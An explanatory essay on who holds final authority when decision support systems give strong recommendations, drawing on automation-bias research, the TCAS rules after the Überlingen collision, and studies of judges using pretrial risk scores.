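# Who Holds Final Decision Authority When Advisory Systems Give Strong Recommendations

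## What it means to advise and what it means to decide

A decision support system is software that gives a person information, a score or a recommendation for a decision that the person formally makes. Suppose a loan officer is reading an application from a bakery. The software estimates a 31 percent chance of default and has already filled in "decline". The officer has seen the bakery's new contract with a supermarket chain and thinks the loan is sound. The officer can sign the decline with one click, but approving the loan requires a written justification and a second signature from a regional manager.

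Courts, hospitals, health insurers, armed forces and law firms now put professionals in roughly this officer's position. The rules usually name a person as the decision-maker. Whether that person actually makes the decision is a separate question, and so is who has to answer for it if it turns out badly.

Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* dates the first systems built around models to the late 1960s and the theory to the 1970s. An early contribution to that theory, Gorry and Morton's *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971), sorts managers' decisions by how much of the work a fixed procedure can do. It uses the economist Herbert Simon's division of decision-making into three phases: finding the problem, working out possible responses, and choosing one. In a structured decision, all three phases follow rules. For example, when stock falls below a set level,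 a formula gives the quantity to reorder. In an unstructured decision, no phase has such a rule, and the manager has to supply the judgement. Gorry and Morton thought interactive computing had the most promise for semi-structured decisions, where rules cover some phases but not others.

Eight years later, Scott Morton (1979) argued in *Decision Support Systems* for keeping the manager because, for some problems, a manager and an automated system decide better together than either does alone. His example was chess, which programs of the time played well enough to beat a poor player. A support system would offer a library of grandmasters' openings, compute the best move once few pieces remained, and in the difficult middle game raise objections to a move or suggest several for the player to weigh. Programs now beat every human player, and a grandmaster who overrules one is usually making a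 mistake. Scott Morton's argument rests on performance, so it can stop being true of a task while the rule that a person must sign stays in force.

### Formal authority, effective authority and accountability

Formal authority is the right, under law or an organisation's rules, to make the final decision. At the bank it belongs to the loan officer. Effective authority is the power to determine the outcome in practice, whoever signs. Much of it belongs to the risk team at head office, which chose the cut-off score and wrote the rule about second signatures but knows nothing about the bakery. Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear its consequences; legal liability is one form of it. Accountability may fall on someone else again, since the bank's compliance director has to write the reply if the baker complains to the regulator.

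An organisation can shift effective authority without changing formal authority, and it may have good reasons to do so, as when a bank wants consistent lending. If the bank gives the officer three hundred applications a day, the officer keeps the same title and still signs the decisions, but mostly loses influence over them. Review becomes nominal when the person approving a decision lacks the time, information or power to decide otherwise. Courts have begun to rule on when such a signature legally counts as a human decision.

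Evidence is mixed on whether making people accountable leads them to use the authority they have. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied the accountability demands on pilots of highly automated aircraft and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, that comparison was made after the fact, and it may only mean that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

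### What makes a recommendation strong

A strong recommendation is advice, right or wrong, that is hard to depart from. Its strength comes from its stated confidence, its position as the default, its track record or the burden of disagreeing. The loan officer faces all four at once.

The software gives a confidence figure with its advice, while the officer has no such figure for their own view of the supermarket contract. Drawing on earlier research, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) list in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* conditions under which people rely too heavily on automation: when it recommends a specific action instead of only supporting analysis, and when users get no case-by-case indication of how confident it is. A confidence figure can help if it varies with the difficulty of the case, because the officer then has a reason to look harder at the doubtful files, but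 a figure that is high on every file only adds pressure to follow the advice.

When a recommendation is the default, it can take effect without the officer being persuaded. If the form already reads "decline" and the officer runs out of time, the recommendation becomes the decision, because only departing from it requires the officer to act.

A system's track record is the most respectable reason to treat its recommendation as strong. A system that was right in 97 of the last 100 cases deserves some deference, which here means adopting a recommendation because the system gave it, without independently judging the case. Jovchevski and colleagues report that people can come to treat a system as more capable than themselves whether they have experienced its record or only heard about it. But a record describes the average case, so the officer can't tell from it whether the software's inputs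 included the supermarket contract.

An officer who disagrees with the software takes on paperwork and the risk of blame. If the officer approves the loan against the software's advice and the bakery fails, the officer is on file as the person who overruled it. If the officer declines a loan that the baker would have repaid, probably nobody ever finds out.

Strong advice can lead experts to act against their own stated rules. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. They then answered on a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Jovchevski and colleagues recount an earlier engine-fire experiment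 in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the healthy engine. Of the pilots who used it, 75 percent shut down that engine, compared with 25 percent of those with a traditional checklist.

### Following and rejecting advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it. A decision that differs from the recommendation is an override.

| | The person follows the advice | The person overrides the advice |
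|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct decision |

Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Two rates summarise a reviewer's performance: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate, which is the share of right recommendations the reviewer overrides. A reviewer can raise the catch rate by overriding more recommendations, right or wrong, so neither rate means much alone.

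The table records what the person did but not what they would have done without the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter scheme in which participants answer first, see the advice, then answer again. Over-reliance then means abandoning a right first answer for wrong advice. If the first answer already matches the advice, there is no way to infer reliance, since the person may simply have reached the same view. Designers also record a first answer to reduce over-reliance, which is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Outside the laboratory, an agency's staff may agree with the software 95 percent of the time because they defer to it or because they judge well, and a log of final decisions cannot distinguish the two.

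Asking staff whether they trust the system also helps little. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour: someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately and found no agreed measure. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so applying results from this literature to judges and physicians requires some caution.

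### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, half with a computer aid that prompted them to act and half with instruments alone. The experimenters told everyone that the instruments were always right, and told the aided group that the aid could be wrong. Aviation Today reported that students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a prompt that the instruments contradicted, students followed the prompt about 65 percent of the time.

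These were students doing a simplified task, but the effect does not seem limited to beginners. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency about automation in both experts and novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a follow-up with 144 students in which two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

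Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias, which matters for assigning blame. In the weak form, the person never looks at the contrary evidence, which resembles negligence. In the strong form, the person sees the evidence and follows the system anyway. They also exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload. That seems right, because calling those errors bias would blame the reviewer for a job that leaves no time to check.

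The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, the rejection of an algorithm's advice even where it outperforms people, especially after seeing it err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants forecast either the success of business students or the rank of American states by airline passengers. Participants then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The 741 people who had watched both perform were among the least likely to choose the model, although 610 of them had seen it do better. High expectations may be part of the explanation. In one study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly.

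Later findings were more mixed. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds), and let them revise their guesses. Participants moved 45 percent of the way toward the advice when told it came from an algorithm and 30 percent when told it came from other people. However, professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

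The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, too, people who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. Aversion in those experiments was largely a reaction to visible error. *In Praise of Computation*, a 2025 paper, found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm as decision-maker, so there is no general preference for either. If people react mainly to visible errors, their trust in the software depends heavily on which errors their institution lets them see. The loan officer hears about approved loans that go bad but never about declined applicants who would have repaid, so the software's mistaken refusals don't hurt its reputation.

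### When a human final say improves accuracy

Take a yes-or-no task in which every case has a right answer. The advice is right with probability p. The reviewer has a catch rate c and a false override rate e. With only two possible answers, overriding wrong advice always produces the right answer and overriding right advice always produces the wrong one. Final decisions are therefore right in two situations: the advice was right and the reviewer left it alone, which has probability p(1 − e), or the advice was wrong and the reviewer caught it, which has probability (1 − p)c. So

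final accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)c.

Without a reviewer, accuracy would be p. Subtracting p leaves (1 − p)c − pe, the errors that the reviewer removes minus the errors that the reviewer adds. This is positive only if

c/e > p/(1 − p).

Suppose p = 0.9, e = 0.05 and c = 0.4. Out of 1,000 cases, the advice is right in 900 and wrong in 100. The reviewer corrects 40 of the wrong ones but overturns 45 of the right ones, so final accuracy is 0.895, slightly worse than the advice alone. The ratio of c to e is 8, and it would have to be above 9 for the reviewer to improve on the advice.

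If p rises to 0.99, the required ratio rises from 9 to 99. A reviewer who still catches 40 percent of errors can then override only about one right recommendation in 250 before review lowers accuracy. If e stays at 0.05, even a reviewer who catches every error brings accuracy down from 99 percent to about 95. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* accordingly favours full automation for rigid tasks with a low probability of system failure.

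Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of the overrides must be correct. In the first example, 40 out of 85 were correct, or 47 percent. An organisation can check this by following up the cases in which its staff disagreed with the system, at least where the correct answer eventually becomes known.

The flight-simulator experiment supplies real numbers. By the counts in Skitka's report, the aid was right on 88 of 100 events, if one treats its silence as advice to do nothing. Students with the aid responded correctly on about 83 of those 88 and on 5.6 of the other 12. That gives e of roughly 0.056 and c of 0.47, a ratio of 8.3 where the task required 7.3. Their final accuracy was 88.67 percent, against 88 for the aid alone and 83.68 for students without it. So the human contribution was positive and very small. (Some of the "false overrides" were surely lapses of attention and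 not disagreements, but the formula treats them alike.)

In practice, c probably changes as p rises. In Skitka's data, the more often students thought the aid gave wrong prompts, the fewer errors of both kinds they made. This is a correlation among 39 people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the worry that people scrutinize a better system less. At the extreme, the reviewer defers completely, c and e are both zero, and final accuracy equals p. The reviewer then has no effect on accuracy but may still be accountable for the result.

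The formula gives all errors equal weight, which is often wrong. If accepting a wrong recommendation does twenty times as much harm as overriding a right one, the required ratio at p = 0.99 falls from 99 to about 5. The reviewer with a ratio of 8 then reduces the expected harm, despite lowering the share of correct decisions.

It also leaves out legitimacy. The baker may reasonably want a person to hear the case, and some laws require a human decision regardless of its effect on the error rate. Having the final say can also make a system acceptable to the people who have to work with it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people are readier to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. An organisation might sensibly accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange, but it should do so knowingly.

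Some decisions have no right answer to check a recommendation against. Software can estimate whether a bakery will default on a loan, but how much risk the bank should take on small businesses in a struggling town depends on what the bank is for. A cut-off score settles that question for every applicant before the loan officer opens the file.

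## Aircraft collision warnings that pilots must obey

Whether two aircraft are about to collide has a right answer, and it becomes known within a minute. Airliners carry a decision support system for avoiding such collisions, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). Under international rules, pilots must follow its advice even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. The case for that rule rests largely on two accidents in which one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

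### From transponder reply to "climb, climb"

TCAS, the equipment that implements the international ACAS standard, is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the agency that coordinates air traffic control across Europe, TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track each aircraft's distance and altitude. Transponders are radio devices that also answer ground radar, and TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet collided over Brazil, although both carried TCAS, because the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing. All 154 people on the Boeing died.

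The unit then estimates how long the two aircraft have left:

time to closest approach ≈ distance / closing speed.

TCAS measures the time until two aircraft would meet, not the distance between them. Two jets closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds when they are 10 nautical miles apart, while a light aircraft closing at 300 knots is 40 seconds away at 3.3 nautical miles. Measuring time gives pilots about the same warning in both cases. TCAS issues an alert only if the aircraft will also be close in altitude.

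A traffic advisory typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach. A recorded voice announces "traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre yet. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. It tells the crew to climb, descend, level off or hold their vertical speed, but never to turn, because TCAS does not track horizontal position accurately enough. The pilots have five seconds to start responding. TCAS re-evaluates the threat every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory until it announces "clear of conflict".

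If both aircraft receive resolution advisories, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one advises a climb and the other a descent. Each advisory therefore depends on the other crew not doing the opposite of what its own unit advises.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on crossing paths, and one controller in Zurich was handling both. His colleague had gone to rest, a night-shift practice their employer had tolerated for years. This timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU.

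| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Crew switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction; crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
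| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official function on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor, who was the pilot in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the control column, then pushed it forward again after the controller repeated the instruction. The controller, who did not know about the advisories, also told the crew to expect traffic on their right, when the Boeing was on their left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

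Either source of advice would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided 1,110 feet below their original altitude, so if the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about that far beneath it. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed while the Boeing descended, the aircraft would have moved apart.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. It also found that the rules and procedures on TCAS from international regulators, manufacturers and airlines were "incomplete and partially contradictory". Regulators had not settled whether a TCAS advisory took priority over a controller's instruction, so the crew had to decide in half a minute.

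The installed version of the software could reverse an advisory that was not working, except when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. EUROCONTROL reports eight more such cases in European airspace in the five years after the accident. A corrected version did not become compulsory for larger aircraft in Europe until December 2015.

A near-collision seventeen months earlier had shown the same danger. On 31 January 2001, near Yaizu in Japan, a controller told a Boeing 747 to descend just as TCAS advised it to climb. Its crew followed the controller, while the crew of an approaching DC-10 followed TCAS and also descended. The pilots saw each other's aircraft and swerved at the last moment to avoid a collision. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people, and the manoeuvres injured 100 of those on the 747.

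### The rule and its exceptions

Two months after Überlingen, ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, wrote to its member states. *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) asked them to ensure that national and airline documents stressed following a resolution advisory, even against a controller's conflicting instruction. The letter referred to a published accident investigation, presumably the Japanese one, since the German report was still two years away. It also said that ICAO's current provisions gave TCAS priority. If they did, they were not clear enough. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators found the provisions ambiguous and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

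The rules, as EUROCONTROL sets them out, now explicitly require pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once, whatever the controller has told them, and to report it by radio as soon as their workload allows. The controller answers "Roger" and must not try to change the aircraft's path. Once the aircraft leaves its cleared path to follow the advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from the other aircraft in the encounter. The controller resumes that responsibility after the crew reports that it is clear of conflict. The procedure is weakest before the first radio call, because the controller may not know that the aircraft is following an advisory and may issue a contrary instruction, to which the pilot has to reply "unable, TCAS RA".

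Pilots may depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. For example, warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching terrain take precedence. These exceptions leave pilots little discretion to act on their own view of the traffic. Even a crew that cannot comply with an advisory must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

Pilots must follow the advisory even if they can see the other aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one and the other crew may be about to act on its own advisory. They must also follow it if they believe it is unnecessary. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss regulator FOCA, gives the example of an airliner that has to break off its approach and climb because TCAS has detected a light aircraft performing aerobatics below.

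### What pilots do in practice

Pilots comply less often than such a strict rule would suggest. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 resolution advisories in twelve months of European radar data. By a strict method, which compares the aircraft's vertical speed with fixed thresholds, pilots were responding correctly after eight seconds in 37.9 percent of cases. The figure was 55.0 percent by a more lenient method, which allows for the time an aircraft needs to change direction. Compliance with advisories to climb or descend never exceeded 33 percent by either method.

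EUROCONTROL still used the 55 percent figure in 2025. IATA, the airlines' trade association, has since built the lenient method into a platform where airlines compare flight data, but its safety report for 2025 gives no compliance rate.

Most of the incorrect responses were not overrides. By the lenient method, another 31.4 percent of pilots moved in the right direction, but too slowly or too little. The remaining 14 percent or so did nothing, overreacted or went the wrong way. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots, whose own accounts give a similar figure, with 15 percent of advisories not followed. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, gives a much higher figure of 34 percent for manoeuvres in the opposite direction, but it uses the strict method, which Michalski and Drozdowski suspect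 over-counts them.

In the survey, the main reason pilots did not follow an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft, which accounted for 45 percent of such cases. False alarms may also contribute. In more than two-thirds of European cases, the aircraft are still legally separated when the advisory comes. Often one of them is climbing fast toward an altitude where it will level off safely, but TCAS has no data on what the autopilot will do next. The pilot, who has that information, has some reason to think the advisory is mistaken. EUROCONTROL nonetheless tells pilots not to make that judgement, since only later analysis can reliably show whether an advisory was needed.

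One response is to automate the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that flies the resolution advisory if the autopilot is on, and presents it as a way to improve on EUROCONTROL's compliance figures. The design allows a delay of at most three to five seconds, depending on how sharply the aircraft then accelerates, and EUROCONTROL says it performs at least as well as manual flying. It comes with every A350 and A380 and with newer A320s and A330s. By September 2021, about a third of the A320 family and of A330s were flying with it enabled. Part of the argument for the function is that an advisory can surprise pilots. Robert Matthews, a former American safety analyst quoted by 50 SKY SHADES, thought that in a real emergency crews "may not be ready to respond emotionally, or otherwise".

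After a traffic advisory, a second Airbus function slows the aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its assigned altitude, which makes an unnecessary resolution advisory less likely.

### Why binding advice is defensible here

The five people in the Tupolev's cockpit had 36 seconds between the resolution advisory and the collision, and they used some of that time to discuss whom to believe. A binding rule lets people settle that question in advance, when they have time to discuss it properly. Most professional decisions allow hours or days, and when they don't, the cause is often a workload that the organisation could reduce.

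The task is also unusually narrow. TCAS advises pilots on vertical speed for less than a minute, and everyone involved wants the same outcome. The relevant facts are mostly distances and altitudes, which instruments measure better than a pilot can judge them at night. Regulators could list the main exceptions in advance because only a few other dangers are urgent enough to matter in that time. Nobody could write a similar list for lending because too many facts might bear on a case.

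TCAS has been tested more than most advisory software. All manufacturers use the same collision avoidance logic, and EUROCONTROL cites a calculation that this logic cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about twentyfold. That figure comes from models and covers the logic alone, so slow pilot responses and faulty transponders presumably make the real benefit smaller. But radar and flight recorders show what happened after each advisory, including those pilots ignored, whereas a bank can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

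Obeying a false alarm usually means only a brief departure from the assigned altitude and some extra work for the controller, while ignoring a genuine one can kill hundreds of people. Because the harms are so unequal, the accuracy condition favours obedience even if many advisories prove unnecessary. A mistaken refusal of credit, by contrast, does the baker real harm.

Coordination is the condition most clearly missing in other professions. EUROCONTROL warns that a wrong response can create more danger than having no TCAS, because the other aircraft's advisory depends on a manoeuvre that never comes. At Überlingen, which source of advice had priority mattered less than both crews giving priority to the same one. TCAS is the better choice because it can advise both crews in the same second, whereas the Zurich controller needed almost eight seconds to give one instruction to one aircraft. This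 argument applies only when both aircraft receive advisories, which happened in just 172 of the 1,084 encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski analysed. In the others, the case for obedience rests mainly on speed, good measurements and the minor consequences of a false alarm. Lending has no equivalent need for coordination, since one officer's override does not make another officer's decision dangerous.

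The two pilots in command at Überlingen had formal authority, but the rules did not tell them clearly whether to obey the controller or TCAS. In practice, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The investigation was meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, but according to FlightGlobal its report criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, more broadly than it criticised anyone else. Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. Only the Boeing's crew, who had followed TCAS, escaped criticism.

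The current rule extends that protection to any pilot who follows an advisory and any controller who does not intervene. Under the rule, those who designed, tested and mandated the system bear the most responsibility if the advisory is wrong.

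## Judges who receive pretrial risk scores

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if a judge releases them before trial. Courts also use risk scores at sentencing to estimate how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. American judges may ignore a risk score, unlike pilots, who must follow a TCAS advisory. Judges often do ignore the scores, which has given researchers thousands of overrides to study.

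### A public score and a secret one

The scoring method for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is public. It uses nine factors to predict three outcomes, according to *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). The factors are the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, any earlier misdemeanour, felony or violent convictions, recent missed court dates, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Race and gender are not among them. The PSA gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for failing to appear in court and for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Under APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts are to report the three results separately, along with the person's result on every factor.

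A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the formula reflected local policy, resources and tolerance for risk. It recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no payment. The scores come from past data, but someone in the county had to decide how much risk justifies cash bail.

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, is much less open. It draws on a person's criminal file and an interview, and it displays three kinds of risk as bars from 1 to 10. Defendants can see the bars and check the answers about their criminal history, but they cannot see how the program weighs those answers, because Northpointe treats the method as a trade secret.

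### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's use of COMPAS risk scores in sentencing him. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scores. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the formula was secret, that they described a group rather than him as an individual, and that they improperly took gender into account.

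Writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State v. Loomis*, held that a judge may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may the score be the determining factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry warnings:

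- Northpointe keeps the formula secret.
- The score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its intended users were corrections staff, not sentencing judges.

Loomis's sentence stood, largely because the judge said it would have been the same without the score. That test is hard to fail, because only the judge is in a position to say whether the score changed the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that courts may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, and worried that the majority had used the two verbs interchangeably. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also admitted that the court had not understood COMPAS and had refused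 Northpointe's request to file a brief about it.

### Scores in Kentucky and Virginia

The *Loomis* limits guard against judges who defer too much, but reformers in Kentucky faced judges who deferred too little. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines what happened after a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions there. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

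Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores before June 2011, when they also began receiving an explicit recommendation, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright used that cut-off to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the prediction. According to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, the recommendations changed bail decisions even where the predictions stayed the same. So the advice influenced judges without giving them new information about the defendant. One plausible reason is that a judge who releases someone on the system's advice can cite that advice to defend the decision if the person commits a crime.

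Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a defendant rated as moderate risk if the defendant was Black than if the defendant was white. (The article credits the study to Stevenson, but it appears to be Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*.) Stevenson's explanation was that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. Some of the gap could reflect facts that judges saw and the tool did not. Still, giving two defendants the same label does not guarantee them the same treatment when a judge interprets it.

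Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined Kentucky alongside Virginia, where judges receive risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Their full study of Virginia, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts that judges were lenient toward young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear. *Judging Risk*, which combined Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that use of the scores varied widely and judges were divided about them.

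Judges in both states might have used the scores less over time because of algorithm aversion. But a judge who thinks youth makes an offender less blameworthy has a different reason to set the score aside, because being young raises the score.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived. For even-numbered cases only, the court commissioner, the judicial officer who decides on bail there, received a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation and the supporting facts. In all cases the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

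The first year produced 1,891 cases. Commissioners granted a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of the 948 cases with it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the commissioners' decisions differed from the recommendation, including in cases where the commissioner never saw it.

| Recommendation and decision | Commissioner did not see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
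|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail, commissioner chose a signature bond | 57% of 344 | 48% of 335 |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, commissioner chose cash bail | 15% of 599 | 11% of 613 |

Overall, decisions matched the recommendation in 76 percent of cases when commissioners saw it and in 70 percent when they did not, so most of the agreement did not come from deference.

The advice may matter most when a commissioner is undecided. Associated Press (2019) described a hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one over an attack on his fiancée. The commissioner called it "a close call", followed the PSA and ordered a signature bond.

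*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the trial's final results, which cover cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Commissioners moved modestly toward the recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45 percent received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 percent when it was not. But new criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly.

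Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have sorted people well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have little effect, since the researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, better predictions could not have improved outcomes much, whoever decided.

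That finding suggests building a different kind of score. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, to develop scores that estimate how much a judge's decision would change the outcome. An ordinary risk score cannot distinguish someone who is likely to miss court whatever the judge does from someone who would attend if the judge set bail.

It is uncertain how far the Dane County results apply elsewhere. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the trial's data with simulated judges to examine how design choices, such as how cases are assigned to judges, change the measured effect on decisions.

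### Whether overrides improve on the algorithm

The largest body of evidence on the quality of overrides comes from an unnamed mid-Atlantic city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided there between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges released 54 percent of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing. They therefore went against the recommendation for about 19 of every 100 defendants, releasing about nine and detaining about ten.

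To evaluate these overrides, the study separates skill from leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge may override the algorithm simply to release more people, which doesn't show how well they predict misconduct, defined as missed court dates or new arrests. If a judge releases 83 of 100 defendants, the study compares them with the 83 who have the lowest algorithmic scores. If the judge's released defendants commit more misconduct than that group, the judge is worse than the algorithm at telling who is risky.

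By this measure, the judges raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and racial fairness. Angelova and colleagues published the final version in 2025 with the same main findings.

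The misconduct rate was 15.9 percent among the people judges released, and the study estimates that it would have been 14.7 percent if they had released everyone. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that the detained would have had a misconduct rate of about 9 percent if released. The margin of error is wide, but judges seem to have detained people who were, if anything, less risky than those they released. Detention still prevented some misconduct, because releasing everyone would have added about 1.5 cases per 100 defendants, even though the rate among those released would have been lower.

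The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't use. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Years of experience made no significant difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the evidence on what the better judges do differently as suggestive, because the sample has only 62 judges.

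### Why judges could depart from the advice

Judges in these places had formal authority and kept most of the effective authority. The city's judges could override a recommendation for any reason, and Dane County's commissioners could accept, modify or ignore one. Recommendations took effect only if they adopted them. They also had information that the software lacked and could return to their established practice.

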